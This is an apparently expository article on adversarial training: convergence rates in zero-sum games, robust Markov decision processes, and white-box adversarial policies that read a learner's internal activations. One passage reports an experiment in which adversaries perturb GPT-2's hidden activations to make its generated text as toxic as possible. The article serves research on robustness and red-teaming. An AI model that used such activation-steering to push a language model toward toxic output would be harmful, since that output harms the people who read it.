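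Fiegel and colleagues reach a rate of $t^{-1/3}$ with an algorithm that works roughly as follows. In round $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, both players take an exploratory step of an ordinary low-regret algorithm, and otherwise both play the average of its strategies so far. By round 1,000 they have explored in about 150 rounds. The players must share a random seed so that they explore in the same rounds. The algorithm must also compute the average strategy, which last-iterate methods are supposed to avoid.

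Progress was slower on methods that don't need a shared seed. Cai and colleagues proved the first rate for payoff-only feedback, $t^{-1/8}$ with high probability, which would mean 100 million rounds to reach a gap of 0.1. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) improved this to $t^{-1/5}$, or 100,000 rounds. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) then reached $t^{-1/4}$ at every round.

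Designers rarely have to accept payoff-only feedback, since, as Zhang notes, self-play can record both players' moves.

### Learning from bad moves

The problem is hard even when the players see the moves, because they see only the pairs of moves they play. Hait and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player has three moves to choose from and $\varepsilon$ is small, positive and unknown. The entries are the learner's losses.

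| | Adversary's move 1 | Adversary's move 2 | Adversary's move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's move 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Learner's move 2 | 1 | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| Learner's move 3 | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | 0 |

The game is symmetric, and move 1 is safe for both players. Move 2 is bad because it loses 1 to move 1. Move 3 does exactly as well as move 1 while the opponent plays only moves 1 and 3, but it loses $\varepsilon$ to move 2.

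Someone has to play move 2 against move 3 to find out whether always playing move 3 is safe. The duality gap is $2\varepsilon$ when both players choose move 3, but $1+\varepsilon$ when one chooses move 2. An algorithm that drops move 2 as soon as it looks bad can therefore never measure $\varepsilon$. A gambler choosing between slot machines doesn't have this problem, because playing a machine shows how good that machine is. In a game, the quality of a strategy depends on the best reply to it, and that reply may be a move that no good player would otherwise make.

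The obvious remedy is to play the estimated equilibrium most of the time and a random move with probability $\lambda$, but as a function of $t$, the number of rounds, its rate is no better than with payoff-only feedback. The players see a particular pair of bad moves only when both explore in the same round and pick those moves, which happens with probability $\lambda^2/d^2$. After $t$ rounds the estimate for that pair is off by about $d/(\lambda\sqrt t)$, while exploring adds about $\lambda$ to the gap. Choosing $\lambda$ to balance the two gives a gap of order $\sqrt d\, t^{-1/4}$, the rate that Hait and colleagues prove for this method.

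Their own algorithm divides training into epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, each player estimates the loss for every pair of moves from its average in the previous epoch. Both saw the same moves and payoffs, so they arrive at the same table $\hat A$ without communicating. Each then computes the equilibrium of a modified game with the payoff

$$x^\top \hat A y + \gamma \sum_i \log \frac{1}{x_i} - \gamma \sum_j \log \frac{1}{y_j}$$

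and plays its side of it for the whole epoch. The logarithms, called a log barrier, grow without limit as a probability approaches zero, so every move keeps some probability. The weight $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the epoch's length.

Suppose this algorithm already has a good estimate of the three-move game. For small $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, the modified equilibrium plays move 1 about two thirds of the time, move 3 about one third, and move 2 with probability about $1.5\gamma$. An opponent that tries move 2 gains $\varepsilon$ against move 3 but loses 1 against move 1, for an average loss of about 2/3. The mixture is safe whether $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 or 0.02, so the players never have to learn exactly how bad it would be to always play move 3.

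The general proof uses the same kind of slack. A player has less data about the moves it uses less often, but at the modified equilibrium, a move with probability $x_i$ must look worse by a margin that grows like $\gamma/x_i$, which covers the larger estimation error. Because the data come from the previous epoch, the proof must also rule out sudden changes of strategy. Hait and colleagues show that no move's probability rises by more than a factor of $16d$ from one epoch to the next. The resulting gap is of order $d^2/\sqrt t$, with high probability at every round.

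The experiments tested the algorithm on two simulated security games, in which a defender moves around a 7-by-7 grid to protect targets from several attackers. The games' payoff tables had 61 by 21 and 39 by 35 moves, and each method played 10 million rounds in each of 10 runs. The comparison included four payoff-only algorithms and the method that adds random moves. The new algorithm had the smallest gap throughout, and for most methods the measured rate was close to the predicted rate.

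This is better than the theorem guarantees. With 61 moves, $d^2/\sqrt t$ is still about 1.2 after 10 million rounds, even before including the constants and logarithms. The gap in such a game can never exceed 2, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for the games in the experiment. Hait and colleagues suspected that the factor $d^2$ was too pessimistic.

### The optimal dependence on the number of moves

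Zhang's algorithm reduces the factor $d^2$ to $\sqrt d$. For a gap of 0.1 with ten moves each, this cuts the number of rounds from a million to a thousand, again ignoring constants. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because when all of the adversary's moves have the same effect, the learner is choosing between $d$ slot machines with noisy payoffs, and finding one within $g$ of the best takes about $d/g^2$ plays.

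The starting point is a trick from *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*. Each player runs a learning algorithm privately and plays the running average of the private strategies. The last iterate is then an average, and it inherits the average's good convergence. The difficulty is that the private algorithms need to know how their strategies would have done against each other, and nobody plays those strategies. With gradient feedback the players can recover this by subtraction. If $\bar y_t$ is the average that the adversary plays in round $t$ and $v_t$ is its newest private strategy, then

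$$A v_t = t\,A\bar y_t - (t-1)\,A\bar y_{t-1}.$$

With noisy payoffs, the subtraction multiplies the errors by about $t$.

Observed moves allow a different correction. Call the learner's played and private strategies $x$ and $u$, and the adversary's $y$ and $v$. In each round:

1. The players draw moves $I$ and $J$ from the played strategies $x$ and $y$, and both see the two moves and the payoff.
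2. The learner estimates how move $I$ would have done against the private strategy $v$. It divides the loss by $x_I$, to make up for how rarely it plays that move, and multiplies it by $v_J/y_J$, to make up for the adversary having drawn its move from $y$ instead of $v$. It needs to know $J$ to do this. The adversary does the same from its side.
3. Each player shifts its private strategy towards moves with low estimated losses.
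4. Each player mixes the private strategy it had at the start of the round into its played average.

Ratios such as $v_J/y_J$ can be huge when a private strategy favours a move that the played strategy almost never uses, and one such round could dominate the estimate. Zhang limits this effect in three ways. First, a small extra term in the denominator caps each estimate but introduces a slight bias. Second, a round in which the ratios add up to more than $d$ gets proportionally less weight, both in the private update and in the average. Third, the private update includes a factor, $x_{t,i}/x_{t+1,i}$ for move $i$, which holds back moves that the private strategy uses much more than the played one. In the proof, this factor contributes a negative term to the regret that cancels the variance of the estimates. Because of the round weights, this cancellation increases the number of rounds needed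 by only one factor of $d$.

The algorithm works in phases because an average that starts from scratch would include poor early strategies. A phase begins with a pair of strategies whose gap is at most $e$, and this pair keeps a fixed weight in the average while the private algorithms learn. The phase ends when the total weight reaches four times the starting pair's. The gap never exceeds $5e/4$ during the phase and is at most $5e/16$ by the end. The new pair starts the next phase, with $e$ halved. A phase takes about $d/e^2$ rounds, so each is roughly four times as long as the last, and the gap after $t$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{d/t}$.

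### When only one player sees the other's moves

All of these convergence rates assume that both players get the same kind of feedback and run matching algorithms. In Zhang's case, each player even tracks the other's private strategy. Adversarial training often treats the two sides differently, and there seems to be no algorithm with a proven last-iterate rate that benefits when only one side sees the other's moves.

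The two-move game of Fiegel and colleagues gives a partial answer. In their proof that payoff-only learning is slow, the learner can't see the adversary's moves but the adversary can use the learner's, and the slow rates still hold. The proof also assumes that the adversary doesn't use its own past moves, which most real algorithms would, so it doesn't settle every one-sided case. The adversary in this game needs no information because its best strategy is the same for every $\varepsilon$, but the learner has to find $\varepsilon$ and can't see the moves that would reveal it. Showing the learner's moves to the adversary therefore doesn't make the learner more robust in this game, but showing the adversary's moves to the learner's algorithm would.

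The slow rates also come from requiring the adversary to stay near equilibrium. If the adversary always played move 1, the learner could measure $\varepsilon$ from payoffs alone in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. A designer who will discard the adversary after training has no reason to require it to play well in every round.

Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves a stronger one-sided result for cumulative payoffs. The learner sees the opponent's moves, but the opponent can play in any way and may even know the payoff table and the learner's current mixed strategy. Nash regret is the amount by which the learner's total payoff falls short of what an equilibrium strategy would guarantee. The algorithm keeps it below a constant times $\log^2 T$ after $T$ rounds. If the learner can't see the opponent's moves, it can't guarantee less than order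 $\sqrt T$ in some games, even ones with two moves per player. Over a million rounds, $\log^2 T$ is about 190 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, though the constant in front of $\log^2 T$ depends on the game and could be large. Low Nash regret also doesn't show that the final strategy is hard to exploit, since the opponent may never have targeted its flaws.

*Last Round Convergence and No-Instant Regret in Repeated Games with Asymmetric Information* (Dinh, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2020) studies a different asymmetry, where only one player knows the payoff table. The other player uses a standard low-regret algorithm and receives gradient feedback. In odd rounds, the informed player plays its equilibrium strategy. This keeps the opponent's strategy roughly unchanged and reveals how far it is from equilibrium. In even rounds, the informed player chooses a strategy that pushes the opponent's next update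 towards equilibrium, with a step that depends on that distance. Both players converge, even when two uninformed low-regret learners would cycle. An adversary that can steer the learner's updates can therefore make the learner more robust, if it has a reason to do so.

### From small tables to neural networks

The round counts above leave out constants, which are enormous in the proofs. With the settings in Zhang's theorem, two moves per player and a 5% chance of failure, the first phase alone lasts at least 4.8 million rounds and only reduces the guaranteed gap from 2 to below 1. Fiegel and colleagues also expect their constants to be high in theory but conjecture that they are reasonable in practice. The security games support the ranking of the methods, but the figures of 100 or 10,000 rounds do not predict how many rounds a real training run would take.

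Learning is harder still in Markov games, where the state changes during play. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ with payoff-only feedback. The best earlier guarantee that held at every round was slightly worse than $t^{-1/9}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds at the new rate and more than a billion at the old one. The theorem requires the expected time to get from any state to any other to be bounded, whatever strategies the players use. A robot that falls over and can't get up breaks this condition unless something resets it. The bound also grows quickly as future rewards count for more. At a discount factor of 0.99, it includes a multiplier of about 32,000, even though the gap in such a game can be at most 100.

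These algorithms also store a separate probability for every move, or for every move in every state. This is impossible for a language model, whose moves are whole messages. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token messages, and at the optimal rate of $\sqrt{d/t}$, reaching a gap of 0.1 would take about 250 billion rounds. Neural networks can learn in far fewer rounds because what they learn from one message carries over to similar ones, but none of these theorems accounts for this.

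## What the adversary sees before it moves

So far, both players have chosen their moves at the same time. If the adversary in matching pennies could look at the coin before guessing, it would win every round, and randomising would no longer help the learner. An adversary that knows only the probability of heads gains nothing against a fair coin. The difference between knowing a player's strategy and seeing its move also matters in longer tasks, where researchers study it with robust Markov decision processes.

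In a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one player, the environment draws each new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the learner's action. In the robust version, an adversary chooses these probabilities within set limits. Engineers use this version when they have estimated the probabilities from limited data and want a policy that works for any probabilities consistent with the data. The adversary represents errors in the estimates, not a real opponent. The same mathematics applies to an adversary that pushes a robot, because a push also changes which state comes next.

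### Three levels of information

Let $P$ be a full set of transition probabilities, with one distribution over next states for each state and action. The uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ contains every $P$ that the adversary may choose. With $\pi$ for the learner's policy, $r_t$ for its reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, the basic problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

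The minimum is inside the maximum, so the adversary responds to a policy it already knows, including the probabilities the learner uses to randomise. It may not know the outcomes of the random draws.

In this basic version, the adversary picks one $P$ before the first step and keeps it for the whole match. Grand-Clément also studies adversaries that choose again at every step and remember all earlier states and actions. Some choose after seeing the current state and action, some after seeing only the state, and some before seeing either. Pinto and colleagues' robot adversary saw only the state because both players acted at once.

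### A process with three states

One of Grand-Clément's examples is small enough to solve by hand. From a start state, the learner picks action 1 or action 2. One action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, and the adversary decides which is which. The good state pays 1, the bad state pays 0, and both lead straight back to the start. The learner therefore makes a choice every second step and collects the payoff one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner that always reached the good state would get

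$$0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1-0.81} \approx 4.74.$$

If the adversary sees the action, it makes that action lead to the bad state. The learner gets 0 whatever its policy.

Suppose the adversary sees only the state, and the learner picks action 1 with probability $x$. The learner reaches the good state with probability $x$ if the adversary makes action 1 the good one, and with probability $1-x$ otherwise. The adversary picks whichever is worse for the learner, so the learner's guaranteed probability of reaching the good state is $\min(x, 1-x)$. This is largest at $x = 1/2$, where the learner gets half the maximum, $0.5 \times 4.74 \approx 2.37$. Memory doesn't help, because the adversary can choose differently on the next visit.

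Now suppose the adversary has to choose one of the two settings before the match and keep it. The learner picks at random on the first visit and sees where it ends up. If it reached the good state, it repeats the action forever. If it reached the bad state, it switches to the other action forever. The first visit is worth $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, and all later ones lead to the good state, so the total is

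$$0.45 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = 0.45 + \frac{0.729}{0.19} \approx 4.29.$$

No policy can guarantee more, because the learner's first choice is right half the time on average over the two settings, whatever it does, and its later choices are already always right.

| The adversary | Chance of reaching the good state | Learner's return |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses after seeing state and action | 0 | 0 |
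| Chooses after seeing the state only | 1/2 on every visit | 2.37 |
| Chooses one setting for the whole match | 1/2 on the first visit, then 1 | 4.29 |

The increase from 0 to 2.37 comes from randomising, and it disappears once the adversary can see the result. The increase from 2.37 to 4.29 comes from the adversary committing to one setting, not from what it sees. An adversary that chose a setting at every step, but before seeing the state, would also hold the learner to 2.37. Its choice matters only in the start state, so it can always choose as if the learner were there.

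### Rectangular uncertainty sets

Seeing the state matters only when the adversary would prefer different responses in different states but can't combine them. The freedom to combine choices is called rectangularity. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose the response in each state independently of its choices in other states. It is sa-rectangular if the adversary can also choose independently for each action within a state. The name comes from rectangles, where any horizontal position can go with any vertical one. In a non-rectangular set, a choice in one state restricts the choices in another.

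The three-state process is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, because exactly one of the two actions must lead to the good state. An adversary that sees the action can still send the learner to the bad state every time, because it only has to respond to the action the learner took. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, against a policy without memory, giving the adversary more information is equivalent to giving it a larger set of environments to choose from. An adversary that sees the action does exactly as much damage as one that fixes a single $P$ from the smallest sa-rectangular set containing $\mathcal P$, which in the three-state process has four settings instead of two. For an adversary that sees only the state, the equivalent set is the smallest s-rectangular set containing $\mathcal P$.

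Another of his examples uses a non-rectangular set. The learner starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and the adversary has two settings. State A works like matching pennies, with action 1 winning under setting 1 and action 2 winning under setting 2. A win gives a reward of 1, and play ends whether the learner wins or loses. In state B the learner's action makes no difference. Setting 1 ends play with no reward, while setting 2 moves the learner to state A, where it acts one step later. The discount factor is 1/2.

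In state B, the adversary always prefers setting 1. If it sees the state, it can use setting 1 in B and still stay unpredictable in A. The learner then gets 1/2 from A and 0 from B, or 1/4 on average. If the adversary also sees the learner's action, the learner gets 0.

If the adversary has to choose before seeing the state, it must use the same setting for both starting states. Let $z$ be the probability that the learner plays action 1 when it starts in A. Setting 1 gives the learner a return of $z/2$. Setting 2 gives it $(1-z)/2$ from starting in A, plus $1/8$ from starting in B (half the matches, discounted by half, with an even chance of winning). The two returns are equal at $z = 5/8$, where each is $5/16$. The learner plays action 1 more than half the time because setting 1 gives it nothing from B, which would otherwise make that setting better for the adversary.

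An adversary that had to keep one setting throughout would do even worse. A learner that arrives in A from B can infer that the setting is 2 and always win with action 2. The $1/8$ becomes $1/4$, the best $z$ is $3/4$, and the return is $3/8$.

| The adversary | Learner's return |
|---|---|
| Sees state and action | 0 |
| Sees the state only | 4/16 |
| Chooses before seeing either | 5/16 |
| Keeps one setting throughout | 6/16 |

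Hiding the state helps the learner only on the first step. Transitions in this example are certain, so from then on the adversary can work out the state from the previous state, the learner's action and its own last choice. The learner should therefore favour action 1 on the first step and then return to an even mix. If it has to use the same probabilities at every step, it can guarantee at most 3/10. When transitions are random, the adversary has to act on a belief, which is a probability for each state the learner might be in. Grand-Clément shows that the adversary's best response to a memoryless learner depends only on this belief.

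### Solving for the best policy

If the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, there is an equation for the learner's value in each state. Write $\phi$ for the learner's mixed strategy in state $s$ and $\mathcal P_s$ for the adversary's options there. The robust Bellman equation is

$$v(s) = \max_{\phi}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a \phi(a)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

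The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, when both players choose as well as they can at this step. An algorithm can start with any guess for $v$, put it into the right-hand side to get a better guess, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. This way of computing long-term values from one-step problems is called dynamic programming, and most reinforcement learning algorithms use some version of it.

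In the three-state process, the good state is worth $1 + 0.9\,v(\text{start})$ and the bad state $0.9\,v(\text{start})$. Against an adversary that sees only the state, the learner reaches each half the time, so

$$v(\text{start}) = 0.9\,\big(0.5 + 0.9\,v(\text{start})\big) = 0.45 + 0.81\,v(\text{start}),$$

which gives $0.45/0.19 \approx 2.37$ again. Against an action-seeing adversary the equation becomes $v(\text{start}) = 0.81\,v(\text{start})$, and the only solution is 0.

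When the adversary sees the action, the minimum moves inside the sum over actions. Each action then has its own worst case, so the learner can take the action whose worst case is best and never needs to randomise. Grand-Clément compares this to a game in which the players take turns, and the state-only case to one in which they move simultaneously. In the simultaneous case the learner may have to randomise, but if the adversary can vary its response in a state along $d$ independent dimensions, some optimal policy uses at most $d+1$ actions there. In the three-state process, $d$ is 1 and the learner mixes two actions.

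An adversary with less information can be harder to analyse. For a general non-rectangular set and an adversary that keeps one $P$ throughout, calculating the worst-case performance of a given policy is NP-hard. The proof rewards the learner in only one state, so the adversary tries to delay the learner's return to that state as long as possible. In the networks the proof uses, the longest possible delay is a tour that visits every state exactly once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic hard problem. A designer may choose a rectangular adversary because its worst case is tractable to compute, even if no real opponent has that much freedom.

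### When the learner remembers more than the adversary

The robust Bellman equation depends only on the current state, so it leaves out any advantage the learner gains from remembering past events. For the three-state process it gives 2.37, which is wrong if the adversary keeps one setting and the learner can remember. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) shows when the equation gives the true value and when it fails.

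Each player has one of three kinds of policy. A history-dependent policy can react to everything that has happened so far. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time. A time-homogeneous policy depends only on the current state. With any of these, an adversary that sees actions can also use the current action. There are nine possible pairings of learner and adversary policies.

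Wang and colleagues check each of the nine pairings in four situations, for 36 combinations. The situations differ in whether the adversary sees the action, whether the learner may randomise, and whether the adversary's options are convex. The options are convex if the adversary may also use any blend of two allowed responses. In the three-state process, an even blend would make each action lead to the good state half the time.

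| Adversary sees | Adversary's options | Learner | Equation holds | Pairings where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and action | Any | May or may not randomise | 9 of 9 | None |
| State | Convex | May randomise | 9 of 9 | None |
| State | Not convex | May randomise | 7 of 9 | History-dependent or Markov learner, time-homogeneous adversary |
| State | Convex or not | Can't randomise | 6 of 9 | The same two, and history-dependent learner, Markov adversary |

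The equation holds in 31 of the 36 combinations. It always holds when the adversary's policy can depend on at least as much of the past as the learner's can, which covers six pairings in each row.

In the first two rows it holds for the other three pairings too, because swapping the maximum and minimum in the equation doesn't change the value. The adversary then has a fixed response that it can announce in advance without helping the learner. In the three-state process, this response is the even blend. A learner facing it gets 2.37 however much it remembers, because both actions have the same effect. So a fixed adversary can hold the learner to 2.37 if blending is allowed, but no lower than 4.29 if it isn't.

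An adversary that draws a new move at each step from a fixed mixed strategy is blending in this sense, and neural-network adversaries often do this. However, the guarantee depends on the adversary finding the right blend. If training leaves it with a 60–40 split, a learner that finds the more favourable action and keeps using it gets $0.6 \times 4.74 \approx 2.84$.

All five failures occur when the learner can use memory or a clock that the adversary lacks. Wang and colleagues attribute them to the learner's ability to experiment, see how the adversary responds and exploit what it finds. Their first counterexample is the three-state process with a payoff of −1 in the bad state. The Bellman equation gives a value of 0. But a learner that tries one action, then either keeps it or switches, breaks even on the first visit and wins on every later one, for a total of 3.84 at a discount factor of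 0.9.

In another counterexample, a clock is enough. The learner begins in a start state and can end up permanently in a state worth 3 or a state worth 0. The discount factor is 0.8, and a fixed adversary has two settings:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | Stay at the start | Half the time stay, half the time reach the state worth 3 |
| Setting 2 | Half the time reach the state worth 3, half the time the state worth 0 | Half the time stay, half the time reach the state worth 0 |

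The Bellman equation gives the start state a value of 1. But playing action 1 at the first step and action 2 at every later step is worth 1.6 under setting 1 and 1.2 under setting 2. If the learner is still at the start after one step, the setting must be 1, so action 2 is the right choice. The learner can infer the setting from the time and its current state, so it doesn't have to remember anything.

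The explanation fits less well when the learner can't randomise. The example adds a random detour through one of two extra states at the start of the three-state process with payoffs of 1 and −1. An adversary that can predict every action sends the learner to the bad state each time, and the Bellman value is −3.84. A learner with memory can play action 1 forever after one detour and action 2 forever after the other. An adversary with only a clock doesn't know which detour the learner took, so it can't do better than chance, and the learner's expected return is 0. A learner with only a clock can alternate the two actions against a fixed adversary and never lose more than about 0.40. Neither learner learns anything about its opponent. The first uses the detour as a source of randomness that the adversary can't see, and the second relies on the adversary being unable to change.

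Wang and colleagues also propose a policy for a learner with memory that faces a fixed adversary. The learner first tries every action in every state often enough to estimate the transition probabilities, then plays the best response to the estimate for the rest of the match. As the discount factor approaches 1, the policy's shortfall per step relative to the best possible policy goes to zero. This result requires that the learner can get from any state to any other under every setting, so that no action it tries is irreversible.

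The gap is easier to see if the learner is scored on its average reward per step over an unlimited match. In the original three-state process, a learner that mixes evenly averages 1/4 per step, because it reaches the good state on half of its visits and each visit takes two steps. A learner that remembers averages 1/2, because one unlucky first visit doesn't affect the long-run average. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) shows that solving the corresponding Bellman equation gives the correct value when both players have memory, but generally not when only the learner does. In the latter case, if every state stays reachable, swapping the maximum and minimum in the equation gives the correct value. The learner then does as well in the long run as if the adversary had told it the setting in advance.

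### Matching the adversary to the task

Wang and colleagues argue that an adversary that is too weak may miss changes the learner will meet in deployment, while one that is too strong makes the learner prepare for worst cases that can't occur. The resulting policy is then too cautious to be practical.

A shop that orders stock each day illustrates the danger of giving the adversary too much information. The adversary sets the probabilities of different levels of demand. These can reasonably depend on the stock the shop already has, which makes the adversary s-rectangular. An sa-rectangular adversary would also see the day's order, and could make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. Customers who don't know what the shop has ordered can't behave like this, so a policy that guards against it gives up profit for no benefit. An adversary that sees the learner's action also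 gives the learner no reason to randomise. This hurts the learner if its real opponents know its policy but can't see its action before they move.

The adversary's memory should match the task in the same way. A time-homogeneous adversary is suitable if the real environment follows fixed probabilities that the designer doesn't know. Wang and colleagues recommend a history-dependent adversary when the environment has hidden variables. For example, if a competitor runs promotions that the shop can't observe, today's demand will seem to depend on what happened last week, and an adversary without memory can't reproduce that pattern.

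## Access to the learner's internal state

A designer can also let the adversary read the learner's neural network during play. Casper and colleagues call such an adversary a white-box adversarial policy. At each step, both players receive the game state $s_t$. Before acting, the adversary also receives a vector $m_t$ of internal values that the learner's network computed from $s_t$. Its policy is $\pi(a \mid s_t, m_t)$, while a black-box adversary's is $\pi(a \mid s_t)$.

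Most other white-box attacks on reinforcement learners use the learner's weights to calculate small, harmful changes to its observations, so the attacker must be able to tamper with those observations. A white-box adversarial policy for a two-player game only reads the network, and it still has to beat the learner with ordinary moves, which it learns by trial and error.

### What the adversary reads

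The vector $m_t$ can include the learner's probabilities for its next action. These don't help the adversary if the learner always chooses its actions with equal probability. If the learner's bias varies between matches, the adversary can use them to see that bias from the first round instead of inferring it from outcomes. If the learner hardly randomises at all, seeing its probabilities is almost as good as seeing its move.

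The adversary can also read the learner's value estimate, which is the network's prediction of the total reward still to come. Many training algorithms compare the actual result of a move with such a prediction to decide whether the move was better than expected. A new adversary has to learn its own predictions from scratch, which takes time. In a zero-sum game its prospects are the negative of the learner's, so

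$$V_{\text{adversary}}(s_t) \approx -V_{\text{learner}}(s_t),$$

and the adversary can start by flipping the sign of the learner's estimate. This is only a rough guide, because the learner formed its estimate while playing other opponents and may be too optimistic against a new one.

Finally, the adversary can read the activations of the learner's network, which show how the learner represents the situation. An image of a football pitch contains thousands of pixel values, which the network has already condensed into the features it uses to choose a move.

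If the learner has fixed weights and no memory, its internal signals depend only on the game state, which the adversary already sees. The best black-box adversary would then be as strong as the best white-box one, because it could learn to predict those signals. Access to the signals saves the adversary from having to learn this, but it adds new information only if the learner has something hidden, such as a memory, a bias that varies between matches, or weights that are still changing.

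### Attacks in simulated football

Casper and colleagues tested these signals in Google Research Football, where each player controls a team of 11. They first trained 20 learners for 50 million steps each. Each learner spent the first half of training against a scripted bot, with a bonus for varied play, and the second half against another learner, with a penalty for randomness. The penalty made the learners more predictable, which probably made their action probabilities more useful to an adversary.

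The weights of the learners were then frozen, and new adversaries trained against them for another 50 million steps under four conditions:

| Condition | What the adversary saw besides the game |
|---|---|
| Black-box control | Nothing |
| Action and value | Action probabilities and value estimate |
| Latent | Activations of the network's final hidden layer |
| Full | All of these |

All three types of white-box adversary learned faster than the control and finished stronger. The latent and full adversaries, which saw activations, did best, and after 5 million steps they matched the control's performance at 50 million. One-sided tests against the control gave p-values of 0.006 for action and value, 0.00001 for latent and 0.00002 for full. It makes sense that the latent adversaries needed no extra signals, since the learner computes both its action probabilities and its value estimate from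 the final layer they observed.

The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, which used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. Each of 18 adversaries received an encoding of ten tokens of text and altered the activations in GPT-2's fourth layer to make the next 15 tokens as toxic as possible. Nine of the adversaries also saw that layer's activations before altering them. These nine were clearly ahead after 90,000 training steps, but the two groups performed about equally after 150,000.

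### Whether the learner becomes more robust

A better attacker helps find faults, but adversarial training also has to repair them. Pinto and colleagues' robust adversarial reinforcement learning treats errors in a simulator as extra forces on the robot. A learner that has trained against an adversary applying such forces should therefore cope better when the real robot is heavier than the simulated one or the floor is more slippery.

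In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a February 2023 workshop paper, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman tested whether white-box adversaries improve this method. They used two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each learner trained in alternation with three adversaries, and in each match one of the three, chosen at random, perturbed the learner's actions. The white-box adversaries saw the learner's action outputs and the activations of a late layer. The researchers trained 40 learners per condition for 2 million steps and kept the 20 that performed best at the end.

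They then removed the adversaries and tested the learners on all 64 combinations of eight masses and eight friction levels. For HalfCheetah, mass ranged from a fifth to three times its normal value, and friction from a twentieth to nearly twice its normal value. The table gives the average reward per match over all the combinations.

| Robot | Trained with no adversary | Black-box adversaries | White-box adversaries |
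|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 902 | 914 | 1,019 |
| Hopper | 673 | 645 | 716 |

White-box training outperformed black-box training by about 11% on both robots, with p-values of 0.111 on HalfCheetah and 0.009 on Hopper. In the comparison with learners trained without an adversary, the p-values were 0.085 and 0.095, so only one of the four tests met the usual 0.05 threshold. Casper and colleagues called the gains "only modest".

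Keeping only the best half of the learners weakens even this result. The statistical tests treat the 20 learners kept as a random sample, but the top half of a group usually varies less than the whole group, so the p-values are probably too low. The selection also favours whichever method gives more variable results. With normally distributed scores, the top half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the group's mean, so two methods with the same mean could end up 80 points apart if their standard deviations differed by 100. The effect would be smaller here, because the learners were selected by their performance on the normal robot and compared on altered ones, but the differences to be explained are only 71 and 105 points.

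In a later revision of *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper and colleagues report a new HalfCheetah test with a different learning algorithm. They trained 50 learners per condition for 2.5 million steps and kept the best 25. White-box training beat training with no adversary (p = 0.036), but it did no better than black-box training. They conclude that whether and how white-box adversarial policies can improve robustness is still an open question. There is therefore much better evidence that internal access makes attackers stronger than that it makes learners more robust.

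One possible reason is that fixing one weakness may leave others. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a learner against an adversary that beat it, the learner became resistant to that adversary. They then repeated the attack on the retrained learner and found a new adversary that instead won by physically getting in its way. White-box access might have helped them find each adversary sooner without making the retrained learner resistant to a wider range of attacks.

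More recent work on the robot method has focused on restraining the adversary. In *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the adversary sees only the state, and its objective is the learner's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of its own pushes. Doubling every push therefore raises this ratio only if it more than quadruples the cost. On a simulated double pendulum, the resulting controller had a lower cost than the other methods at every level of force tested, including one stronger than any in training. Its advantage was smaller on the easier single pendulum.

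*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* also gives the adversary only the state, but reduces the adversary's reward when the learner is already close to falling. In a test with a simulated walker, an adversary that eased off in these situations produced a better and more consistent learner than one that ignored the risk of a fall. An adversary that pushed harder in these situations made training unstable.

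### Predicting the learner instead of reading it

An adversary without internal access can use a model of the learner instead. The black-box attackers in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) train a second policy to approximate the target and practise on it. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained an imitator on records of the learner's play. The imitator predicts the learner's next action at each step, and the adversary receives this prediction alongside the game state.

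Tests in four games between simulated robots compared this method with an earlier one that has a similar objective but no imitator. The predictions raised the adversary's win rate from 36% to 73% in a sumo match between humanoids and from 80% to 85% in a penalty-kick game. In a game where one robot tries to block another's path, the win rate fell from 68% to 58%. It stayed at 2% in a sumo match between four-legged robots, where a draw is easy to get.

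Bui and colleagues also blanked out the part of the adversary's input that showed the learner. In humanoid sumo, the adversary with predictions still won 69% of its games, but the one without them dropped from 36% to 1%. The imitator that made the predictions could still see the game, so its predictions apparently made up for much of the missing input.

Unlike the football study, this one also retrained the learners. The next table gives their win rates over 1,000 games against the ordinary opponent that came with each game and against another adversary trained with an improved imitator.

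| Game and opponent | Original learner | Retrained against adversary without predictions | Retrained against adversary with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty kick, ordinary | 71% | 70% | 87% |
| Penalty kick, further adversary | 10% | 52% | 82% |
| Blocking, ordinary | 62% | 63% | 71% |
| Blocking, further adversary | 33% | 58% | 78% |
| Humanoid sumo, ordinary | 93% | 79% | 94% |
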